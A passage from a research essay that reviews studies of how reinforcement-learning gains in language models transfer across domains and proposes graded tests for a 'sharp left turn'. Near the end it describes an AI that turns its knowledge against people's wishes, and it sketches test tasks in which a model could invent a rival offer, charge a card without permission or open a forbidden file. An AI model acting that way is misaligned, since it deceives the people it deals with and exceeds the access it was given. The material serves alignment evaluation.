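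The low baseline also looks wrong. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on the same collection of mathematics problems. Their trained copy scored 66.1 per cent on ACPBench, almost the same as Huan and colleagues' 65.4, but their base model scored 54.3 instead of 10.7. Using 54.3 in the formula lowers the index to about 14. On MATH-500, too, the two teams' trained copies scored nearly the same (87.8 and 87.4 per cent), but their base model scores differ by 15 points. The most likely reason is formatting, since ACPBench is multiple-choice and guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, well above 10.7.

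Dividing by the mathematics gain also makes the copy that learned the least mathematics appear to have transferred the most. Huan and colleagues trained this third copy by imitation on shorter solutions, and it improved by only 4.6 points in mathematics. Its index for other reasoning is 741.5, the highest of the three copies, although it got worse at programming and medicine.

The sign of the index is more informative than its size. In a wider comparison, the index for tests that need little reasoning was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. Experimenters who report a ratio should also give the raw scores, compare each baseline score with the score expected from guessing, and recalculate the ratio with each test left out in turn.

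### Which domains improve from training on others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems each. The problems included logic problems about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and puzzles of 36 other types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

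| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on. All four copies began as the same model, so the fairest comparison is between their final mathematics scores. The copy trained on mathematics reached 66.3 per cent and the others reached 58.4 to 62.6 per cent, so only about four to eight points of its gain depended on practising mathematics. Logic and puzzle scores, however, rose substantially only when the model trained on the same kind of problem.

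The science column gives scores on GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The copies started at about 10 per cent, and the score rose to 19.6 per cent with mathematics training and 21.5 per cent with logic training. Those gains show a model learning to give an answer at all, so they are not evidence about its knowledge of science.

An earlier and larger study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), found the same division. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other domains. Logic, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables improved mainly after training on the same domain. For each run, the researchers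 kept the saved version with the best average over all the tests. This breaks the rule against using held-out scores to make training choices, and it probably inflated the transfer. Even so, training on other domains hardly improved logic, output prediction or table questions.

Both groups suspect that the pattern arises because Qwen models were pretrained on a lot of mathematics and far fewer logic puzzles, so almost any practice in reasoning brings out their mathematical ability. Neither group measured how much of each the pretraining data contained, but the explanation fits Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21 points. If it is right, mathematics is a poor held-out domain for a Qwen model, because one should expect gains there from training on nearly anything.

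Difficulty also affects transfer. Within mathematics and programming, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found plenty of transfer to easier tests but much less to the AIME or LiveCodeBench. Training on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of ordinary ones raised the AIME score by a further 5.9 points but left the model 9.2 points worse on an easy programming test. Testing the same model only on easy problems or only on hard ones could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about transfer.

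Training on one task can quickly improve performance on several closely related tasks at once. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent's action. After training only on command-line sessions, a model scored 14.2 points higher on those, 11.5 higher on software engineering, 11.8 higher on web search and 5.0 higher on a protocol for calling tools. The gains in all the areas it had not trained on appeared within ten training steps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes them to general knowledge of how environments behave. But ten steps is very little time to acquire such knowledge, and the model had never practised this kind of prediction, so it may largely have been learning what the task was. Either way, it is normal for four scores to rise together within ten steps when the tasks have the same form.

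Even within a family, some tasks help each other and others interfere. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on six social tasks, mostly kinds of negotiation. Training on haggling over classified ads raised the model's score in a simulated marketplace from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on the Calendar task lowered its scores on the other five by an average of 0.06. After *ROSS* trained its model on programming, the model's score fell by 1.8 points on the 2025 AIME and rose by 1.6 on the 2026 AIME. Each exam has 30 questions, so each change is about half a question.

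The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science until it scored 38.3 per cent on GPQA, but its score fell to 25.4 per cent after they trained it on mathematics. When they trained on mathematics first and science second, it scored 40.8 per cent. A model's score on a held-out domain can therefore fall because the model is forgetting what it learned in an earlier stage of training.

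### From puzzles to competition mathematics

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) tested distant transfer by training OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on four kinds of grid-based logic puzzle and no mathematics problems. The model was then tested on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very difficult competition problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct.

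The starting model solved 16 per cent of the problems. Training it to imitate a stronger model's puzzle solutions raised this to 23 per cent, and ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised it to 29 per cent. A different version of reinforcement learning, which gave extra reward for correct solutions that the imitation-trained model would have found improbable, reached 36 per cent. Each step is only six or seven problems and could be partly due to chance, but the total gain of 20 problems is harder to attribute to chance.

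The researchers trained a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning, for example as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On the mathematics problems, the average number of labelled passages per solution rose from 2.8 in the starting model to 19.6 after it had imitated puzzle solutions. Checks rose from 0.1 per solution to 4.0, and hypotheses from almost none to 2.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the length of unbroken runs of calculating and checking, but cut hypotheses by 70 per cent and backtracking by 80 per cent. The extra reward for unusual solutions restored much of the lost hypothesising and backtracking.

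This looks like far transfer through a bottleneck skill. The model had already learned a good deal of mathematics in earlier training, and training on puzzles taught it to search and to check its work, which helps with both puzzles and mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues also attribute the gain to better use of existing knowledge.

Some doubts remain about how far the skill transferred. The puzzle solutions came from a stronger model, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which had been trained heavily on mathematics. The student saw no mathematics problems, but it imitated the style of a model that had learned to reason on them. Its solutions also became much longer, and longer reasoning helps on nearly every kind of task. A useful control would be to give the starting model the same amount of reasoning by other means, or to train it on solutions from a model that had never trained on mathematics.

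### The same data in two models

All the matrices came from Qwen models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also ran their mathematics training on Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, and its scores changed differently from the Qwen model's. The table gives the change in percentage points on ten of the fourteen tests outside mathematics.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
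| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | −8.4 | −1.7 |
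| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | −7.7 | −1.2 |

After mathematics training, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the fourteen tests, close to the seven expected if the directions were unrelated. The direction of Qwen's change on a given test therefore did not help predict the direction of Gemma's.

However, Gemma gained only about 2 points in mathematics itself, while Qwen gained 12, so Gemma had less to transfer, and some of its smaller changes may be noise. Gemma had also already been through instruction training, whereas Qwen was a raw base model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the earlier instruction training. It does show that a result from a single base model is a weak guide to what the same training will do to other models.

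The last two rows matter most for claim 2, that alignment techniques fail as capabilities generalize. Qwen became much better at mathematics and less likely to refuse harmful requests, though nobody had trained it to comply. Instruction following and the detection of false statements got worse by similar amounts, so a more ordinary explanation is that training on mathematics weakens behaviors it doesn't exercise. Researchers who measured only mathematics and refusals in an analogue experiment might present the same pattern as a small sharp left turn. Anyone who measures restrictions before and after a jump should therefore also measure a few harmless habits. If those decline just as much, the loss is probably ordinary forgetting.

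### Transfer as reweighting

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that these results are mixed because reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategy a model picks. They gave 240 questions to the Qwen base model and to the copy trained on mathematics, collected 16 answers to each question from each model, and had a language model sort the answers by strategy. The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the trained copy used 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained copy used binary search all 16 times.

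In 12.7 per cent of its answers, the trained copy used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be absent from all 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

The theory behind this account treats an answer as two choices, first of a strategy and then of the steps that carry it out. With a single training problem, the probability of choosing strategy *z* on a new problem follows this rule:

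$$\text{new}(z) \propto \text{old}(z) \times \left(\frac{\text{probability of } z \text{ on the training problem, after training}}{\text{probability of } z \text{ on the training problem, before training}}\right)^{c}$$

Here *c* measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. At *c* = 0, training on one has no effect on the other.

The same training can help one task and harm another, even when both are equally similar to the training problem. In an invented example, a model can either reason at length or make one short tool call. On a mathematics problem it chooses each half the time, and training raises long reasoning to 90 per cent, which multiplies the odds of long reasoning by 9. On a new problem with similarity *c* = 0.5, the model used to reason at length 40 per cent of the time. The odds there rise by a factor of √9 = 3, from 2:3 to 2:1, so the model now reasons at length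 67 per cent of the time. Success therefore rises from 40 to 67 per cent if the new problem needs long reasoning, but falls from 60 to 33 per cent if it needs the short tool call.

Something similar happened on ToolUse. One task asked for facts about axolotls, and the base model made a single correct tool call. The trained Qwen made the same call, but then generated made-up replies from the tool and called it again, so its answer was marked wrong.

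The account also explains why two models can respond differently, since models differ in which strategies they tend to use and which problems they treat as alike. But nobody has measured *c* for the real tasks, so for now the theory can fit either a gain or a loss after the fact. It also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can show that reweighting them is enough to produce such gains and losses, but not that training never adds a new one.

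Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, ran a small controlled experiment using an invented arithmetic with scrambled symbols. They trained a small Qwen model to solve problems forwards, backwards or both ways. Models trained on both methods at first used them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then taught these models which method suited which problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95 per cent. Models trained on only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent and never started using the other. They did get better at carrying out the method they had, provided the new problems were harder than the old ones.

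### Success in a thousand attempts

If training only changes how often a model picks each strategy, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. When a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,024.

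According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the dispute took shape when Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that trained models outperform their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models often catch up after many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 attempts per problem, including for models trained on mathematics.

| Model and test | One attempt: base, trained | 1,024 attempts: base, trained |
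|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 73.0%, 87.1% | 97.8%, 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7%, 33.5% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0%, 24.0% | 76.7%, 83.3% |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 36.7%, 46.0% | 100.0%, 97.5% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8%, 9.9% | 34.0%, 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1%, 20.5% | 66.7%, 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1%, 7.3% | 16.0%, 30.0% |

Reweighting can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 0.5 per cent of the time. With 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 95 per cent and lowers the second to 0.001 per cent, average accuracy nearly doubles, but the model will almost always fail to solve the second problem in 1,024 attempts.

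Some of the rows are nearly useless as evidence of ability because a model can get questions right by guessing. On a test with four options, random guessing gets 99 per cent of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts, so the base model's perfect score on GPQA-Diamond means little. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of producing a given answer within 1,024 attempts. The base model's lead on AIME 2024 came from two questions, one that it got right three times and one that it got right once, which could easily be luck. On AIME 2025, the trained model got one question right 24 times that the base model never solved, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

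BoxNet, a task from a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, gives the clearest sign that training widened the models' range. Both models improved on it after training only on mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that reweighting can also explain this, if training made a valid but very rare strategy more common.

The result also depends on the model and on how its answers are sampled. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' study, the smaller base model overtook its trained version on the AIME after 64 attempts, but the larger base model never did. On Zebra Puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from clues, training on all six domains widened the range of problems both models could solve. Making the trained model's answers more random also recovered some of the successes it seemed to have lost.

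### Evidence that training adds abilities

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task that a model could not do at all. They rewrote *Manufactoria*, an old computer game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, as a small programming language that could not have been in any model's training data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Given these 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below 0.03 per cent.

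Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never solved a problem and so never received a reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems. Its score then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent, much as in grokking.

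Whether this ability is new depends on what counts as already having it. A language model gives nearly every possible program some tiny probability, so in a trivial sense all training just changes the probabilities of programs the model could already write. Qu therefore asks whether a complete solution appears within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, the model could not solve these puzzles before training but could afterwards. Partial credit probably helped build up the solution by making each useful fragment more common. The same method failed on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, where the model still solved none.

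This large, sudden jump may reflect a real new ability, so it matters how far abilities learned this way spread. Sun and colleagues tested that with another task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training on six basic kinds of problem again produced a jump, to about 70 per cent. The model then solved 50 to 75 per cent of slightly harder problems, 15 to 50 per cent of medium ones and fewer than 10 per cent of hard ones. It solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, compared with almost none before. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever, even though these were also about bouncing balls.

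The ability to combine known skills seems to be the most plausible gain from reinforcement learning. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tracked the structure of each solution, meaning which calculations feed into which. After training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and used structures absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced structures first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

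Qu argues that whether training adds abilities depends on what the base model can already do. He proposes measuring two things before training, which are how often the model produces a complete solution and how often it can carry out each step on its own. If both are high, training should mainly raise the success rate on a single attempt, and do little for the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. If the model can do the steps but almost never combines them, training may teach it to do so, and success over many attempts should rise as well. If it can't do the steps, reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. In Qu's tests on three small models, training failed when a model knew every step but never produced a complete solution. Training began to work after the model was given a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps.

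An experimenter can take the same two measurements in each held-out domain. Suppose a base model can find the relevant clause in a contract and can apply a clause to a set of facts, but almost never does both in one answer. If it starts doing both after training on mathematics, a way of combining steps has transferred. If instead the base model couldn't apply a clause even when someone pointed to it, but can after the training, then the training has had an effect that we wouldn't expect from any of these studies.

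## How much transfer an experiment should have to show

Training in one domain often raises scores in a few others, so a little transfer isn't enough to make a jump comparable to a sharp left turn. Nobody appears to have published a threshold for how much is enough. Claim 1 refers to many domains without giving a number, and Soares said only that he hoped to recognize the important thresholds when he saw them.

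Two published scales of generality grade what a system can do, but an analogue experiment has to grade how far a gain spread. A gain can be narrow in a very capable system or broad in a weak one. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates performance separately from the range of tasks a system can handle, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that it offers no single threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from mastery of one specific task to mastery of every human cognitive task.

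The closest published scale comes from *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI agents that improve at games by rewriting their own prompts, notes and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. It tested each agent on games it had already played, new instances of the same game, harder instances, other games that need the same main ability, and games that need a different one. On new instances of the same game, 16 of 18 combinations of method and game improved. On games that need a different ability, the paper reports only one method, which improved in five of eight pairings. It sets no threshold for how many of the eight would have to improve for the gain to count as general.

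Any threshold therefore has to be argued for. The grades and numbers below are a proposal.

### Five grades of transfer

| Grade | What improves | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task | None about breadth, though it can show abrupt learning in one domain |
| 2 | Close relatives of the task (near transfer) | Generalization within a domain, which falls short of claim 1 |
| 3 | Several held-out domains far from the task | A limited form of claim 1 |
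| 4 | Nearly all held-out domains, at the same time | Claims 1 and 1a, and also 1b if the gains are abrupt |
| 5 | The same as grade 4, including planning, modelling people and learning unfamiliar domains | The same claims, for the abilities that make the prediction dangerous |

Claim 2 is not in the table because testing it requires measuring alignment at every grade. Experimenters can't test Claim 3, that humans can't intervene, with models they can switch off.

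Even grade 2 requires more than a high score on the target task. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Qwen model on 64 programming problems, one by imitating reference solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. They compared the copies when both solved about 70 per cent of the training problems, so that neither had an advantage from having learned them better.

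| Test problems | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems | 26% | 69% | 71% |
| The same problems, solved in another programming language | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| The same problems, retold as a different story | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Different problems needing the same type of algorithm | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| Unrelated programming problems | 22% | 20% | 34% |

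The imitation copy's gain disappeared when the story changed, while the other copy still scored 12 points above the base model on unrelated problems. Since every test was a programming problem, even the better result only reaches grade 2.

For grade 3, "several" should mean at least four domains, each far from the target in several respects. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives an example of one far domain. It reports that agents selected on other research tasks made some of their largest gains when optimizing the core of a weather-forecasting model. The selection tasks included neither weather forecasting nor that type of problem. But the result comes from one task and three random seeds.

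The training also has to cause the gain. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) accepts a claim of improvement across tasks only if the system uses what it retained from earlier tasks on the new ones and this contributes to its performance. If an agent keeps notes, an experimenter can delete them and see whether the gain disappears. For a retrained model, the equivalent check is to give the base model the same prompt, tools and amount of reasoning.

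Grade 5 adds three abilities because the threat depends on them. The system Soares describes would have to carry out long plans and anticipate what people will do to use its knowledge against their wishes. The third ability, learning unfamiliar domains, is also central to what many researchers mean by general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), for example, defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information.

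A test of learning should measure improvement during the test. The experimenter could give a model the legal code of the fictional island and fifty disputes, with feedback after each. Suppose the base model gets 30 per cent of the first ten right and 35 per cent of the last ten, while the trained model goes from 30 to 60. The trained model has become better at learning. If it had scored 60 per cent throughout, it would have become better at legal reasoning, but it would not have shown any learning. (Ten disputes are too few for a reliable percentage, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with many invented codes.)

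### Breadth: ten domains out of twelve

"Nearly all" can reasonably mean ten domains out of twelve. Requiring all twelve would be too strict, because a general improvement can leave a few weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. Six domains would be too few, because they could easily all depend on one narrow skill, such as arithmetic.

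Using many domains matters more than using many questions in each. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed how reliably tests of AI agents rank the underlying models. On a scale from 0 to 1, it projects a reliability of about 0.44 for a single benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over nine benchmarks.

The same principle applies to gains. Suppose an experimenter can afford 2,400 questions, and that the true gains differ between domains with a standard deviation of 10 points. With *d* domains, the standard error of the average gain, as an estimate for all domains of this sort, is:

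$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{d} + 1.4^2}$$

The 1.4 points come from the limited number of questions and don't depend on how the experimenter divides them among domains. Three domains of 800 questions give a standard error of 5.9 points, twelve domains of 200 give 3.2, and twenty-four of 100 give 2.5. But with only 100 questions per domain, the gain in any one domain has a standard error of about 7 points, which makes it hard to count how many domains improved. Twelve domains of 200 questions are a fair compromise.

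A count of domains can still mislead if the tests all have the same format. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning could reflect a general capability, but could also depend on familiar interfaces or short tasks. Adding a thirteenth domain with the same interface wouldn't help distinguish these explanations, so at least a few of the twelve should involve long tasks, tools or another person.

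Experimenters should report losses as well as gains. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent trying to improve its general abilities rose from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent on a graduate science test but fell to 77.2 per cent on a test of factual knowledge. Another agent, told to improve its knowledge, rose from 82.0 to 88.0 per cent on the factual test but fell to 53.0 per cent on the science test. An average can hide such trade-offs. Reynolds recommends reporting the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, alongside the ordinary average.

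### Size: half of what direct training achieves

A gain of 10 points may be impressive in one domain and trivial in another. One remedy is to divide the gain by the room left for improvement, as both Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent then counts as one sixth, because it covers 10 of the remaining 60 points. This measure becomes unstable when the starting score is near the top. One of Xu and colleagues' agents fell from 0.903 to 0.728 on a game with a reference score of 1, which is a change of −179 per cent by this measure.

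A better comparison is with a second copy of the base model, trained directly on the held-out domain with the same amount of computation:

$$\text{relative transfer} = \frac{\text{gain in the domain from training on the target task}}{\text{gain in the domain from training on the domain itself}}$$

If mathematics training raises a model's law score from 40 to 50 per cent, and training a separate copy on law raises it from 40 to 60, relative transfer is 0.5, the first gain divided by the second. The law-trained copy is used only for comparison, so law remains a held-out domain for the model under study.

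The average relative transfer should be at least one half. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiment with mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, each copy's average relative transfer to the other three domains was between 0.20 and 0.52, and the highest figures came largely from easy gains in mathematics and science. Ordinary training therefore achieved at most about one half on three kinds of short reasoning problem, so reaching one half across twelve more varied domains would be unusual.

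*The Trinity* (2026) reports something similar for agents that improve themselves over several rounds. The rounds after the first added 9.4 points on the benchmarks used for training and 6.4 on unseen ones, or 68 per cent as much. But the unseen benchmarks may have been easier to improve on. Comparing two copies on the same domain avoids this problem.

Relative transfer can exceed 1. One of Xu and colleagues' agents scored 1.191 on a farming game after practising a combat game, while an agent that had practised farming scored 1.179. The score before practice was 1.048. The 0.012 difference is tiny, and a ratio above 1 may mean only that the direct training was poor. Experimenters should check that direct training produced a substantial gain before dividing by it.

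Twelve directly trained copies are expensive. An experimenter with less money could train copies for four domains, chosen at random before seeing any results.

### Timing: rises that coincide

An experiment supports claim 1a only if the gains happen at about the same time. An experimenter can record when in training each domain reached half its final gain, and require at least ten domains to reach that point within a span of one tenth of the training run.

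Finding when a domain's score rises takes more questions than measuring its final gain. With 200 questions per domain and a score near 40 per cent, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too large to date a rise of 10 points. A thousand questions reduce it to about 1.5. Another method needs fewer questions: divide the twelve domains into two groups of six beforehand and compare the groups' average curves, which have a standard error of 1.4 points. This method can miss domains within a group that rise one after another.

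Ordinary causes can also make scores rise together, as they may have in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The experimenter should repeat the run with a different random seed. If scores in ten domains rise together at step 3,000 in one run and at step 7,000 in another, a scheduled change in the training can't explain the timing. A formatting habit could still explain the shared rise, so the domains should use different answer formats.

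Experimenters who test a model throughout its training should choose the final training step in advance, because they may otherwise be tempted to stop when the held-out scores look best. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system used the same 20 examples both to propose changes to itself and to decide which to keep. Its average score on those examples rose by 24.4 points. On 100 separate test examples, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after one round and had become a loss of 2.2 points by the tenth.

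### A worked design with twelve domains

Suppose a team trains a model on competition mathematics and tests it before and after on 200 questions in each of twelve held-out domains: contract law, chemistry, medical cases, accounting, programming contests, historical sources, travel planning, warehouse scheduling, price negotiation, stories about what people know, card sorting, and the legal code of a fictional island. Before the training, the model scores about 40 per cent in each domain.

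Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for the standard errors. For one score it is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

The standard error of a single score is 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 5 points. The average difference over twelve domains has a standard error of 5/√12, or about 1.4 points.

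If the gain is broad, scores in all twelve domains might rise by 10 points. If it is narrow, scores in chemistry, accounting and programming might rise by 40 points each while the other nine stay the same. The average gain is 10 points in both cases, seven times its standard error, so a team that reported only the average couldn't tell them apart.

| | Broad result | Narrow result |
|---|---|---|
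| Average gain | 10 points | 10 points |
| Median gain | 10 points | 0 points |
| Standard deviation across domains | About 5 points, from noise alone | 18 points |
| Standard error based on that spread | 1.4 points | 5.2 points |
| *t* (average gain divided by that error) | About 7 | About 1.9 |
| Domains that rose | 12 | 3 |
| Average without the three largest gains | About 8 points | 0 points |

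The *t* value takes account of how much the gains differ between domains. With twelve domains, it has to exceed about 2.2 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the narrow result only just fails. It would pass a one-sided test, where the threshold is 1.8. If six domains rose by 20 points and six stayed flat, *t* would be 3.3. Taking account of the spread is therefore not enough, and the team also has to count the domains that rose.

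*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) explains why it is invalid to count improved domains by testing each one for significance. With a 5 per cent risk of error in each domain, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one false gain among twelve independent domains in which nothing changed. This method can also miss real gains. A domain has to show a gain of about 8 points to be significant by itself, and with a true gain of 10 it will do so only about 65 per cent of the time. Even if all twelve domains improved by 10 points, the team would probably find only about eight significant gains.

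A simpler rule works better with 200 questions. Under this rule, a domain counts as having risen if its measured gain is more than 5 points, and ten domains must rise. The narrow result would pass less than once in ten thousand experiments, and the broad result about 72 per cent of the time.

The team can raise the 72 per cent pass rate without writing more questions. Miller recommends using the same questions before and after and analysing the change on each. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5, the standard error for one domain falls from 5 points to 3.5, and the broad result passes 94 per cent of the time.

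Related questions, by contrast, increase the standard error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. If the same were true of 200 questions about twenty contracts, they would give only as much precision as about 22 independent questions.

A team that wants to state with 95 per cent confidence that at least ten domains improved can use a method that Dror and colleagues recommend. It calculates a *p*-value for each domain, meaning the probability of a gain at least that large if nothing had changed, and sorts the twelve from smallest to largest. To claim that at least *u* domains improved, it must find that:

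$$(12 - u + 1) \times p_{(u)} \le 0.05$$

Here *p*<sub>(u)</sub> is the *u*-th smallest value, and the condition must also hold for every smaller *u*. For ten domains, the tenth-smallest *p*-value must be below 0.017. The broad result would rarely meet this requirement with 200 questions per domain, but almost always would with 400 and the paired analysis.

The last requirement is that the gain should be spread across domains rather than concentrated in a few. The gains need not be equal, since a real general improvement will help some domains more than others. The team can leave out the three largest gains and require the average of the rest to be at least half the original average. In the broad result, the average falls from 10 points to about 8, because the three largest gains are partly luck. In the narrow result, it falls to zero.

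Suppose direct training raises the score in each domain by 20 points. Relative transfer then averages 0.5 in both results, so the narrow result meets the size requirement but fails the breadth and pattern requirements. If all the comparisons use the same base-model answers, the standard error of relative transfer is about 0.2 in a single domain, which is too imprecise to be useful, and about 0.06 for the ratio of the average gains.

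A result that meets all four requirements reaches grade 4. To reach grade 5, it must also show gains in travel planning, scheduling, negotiation, the stories about what people know, card sorting, and the island's legal code. Card sorting and the legal code are scored by improvement during the test.

### Alignment tests in the same domains

Claim 2 is that alignment fails as capabilities generalize. To test this, the team has to measure alignment in the domains where capability rose. A model that gets better at negotiation may still refuse to explain how to commit burglary in a chat, but that refusal is little evidence of whether it will lie to a seller.

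Alignment training can have strong effects on tasks close to its own examples and none on tasks further away. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model: one trained on documents about AI systems behaving well, one on documents about AI systems behaving badly, and one on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and scored similarly in science and programming. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On agentic tasks, their average alignment scores did not differ significantly. On a benchmark covering twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

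The tests before training are just as important, because alignment can be weaker in a domain even without a jump in capability. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) found that rewriting inputs without changing their meaning weakened models' refusals, fairness and resistance to flattery, while the models kept much of their competence.

In each of the twelve domains, the team could add tasks with a restriction that the model would benefit from breaking. For example, the model could be forbidden to charge a stored credit card without permission when planning travel, to invent a rival offer when negotiating a price, or to open a file that contains the hidden rule when sorting cards.

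A model can break a restriction only if it is able to. Suppose the base model finds a restricted file in 20 per cent of runs and opens it in half of those, a violation rate of 10 per cent. After training, it finds the file in 80 per cent of runs and still opens it half the time, so the violation rate rises to 40 per cent. The model has become four times as likely to break the restriction because it is better at finding the file, with no change in its tendency to open it. The team should report both the total violation rate and the rate among runs in which the model had the opportunity.

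Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes several safeguards for measuring such changes:

- Compare two samples from the same unchanged model, to see how much apparent change is noise.
- Create changes of known strength on purpose, to check that the test can detect them.
- When the test finds no change, state how large a change it could have missed.

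With 200 restriction tests per domain and a violation rate of 10 per cent, the measured change in one domain has a standard error of 3 points. A finding of no change in that domain would still be consistent with a rise of about 6 points. For the average over twelve domains, it would be consistent with a rise of just under 2 points.

Kaplan's own experiments show how easily a test can miss a change. He trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven aspects of alignment did not move, although two had clearly shifted. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The team should therefore test alignment with and without reasoning, and report each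 domain and each kind of restriction separately.

The design must also be able to support the opposite view, considered in Byrnes's review, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. If capability rises in eleven domains and violations given the opportunity stay the same or fall in all eleven, the result should count as evidence for this view, and the team should say so before starting.

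### How high to set the bar

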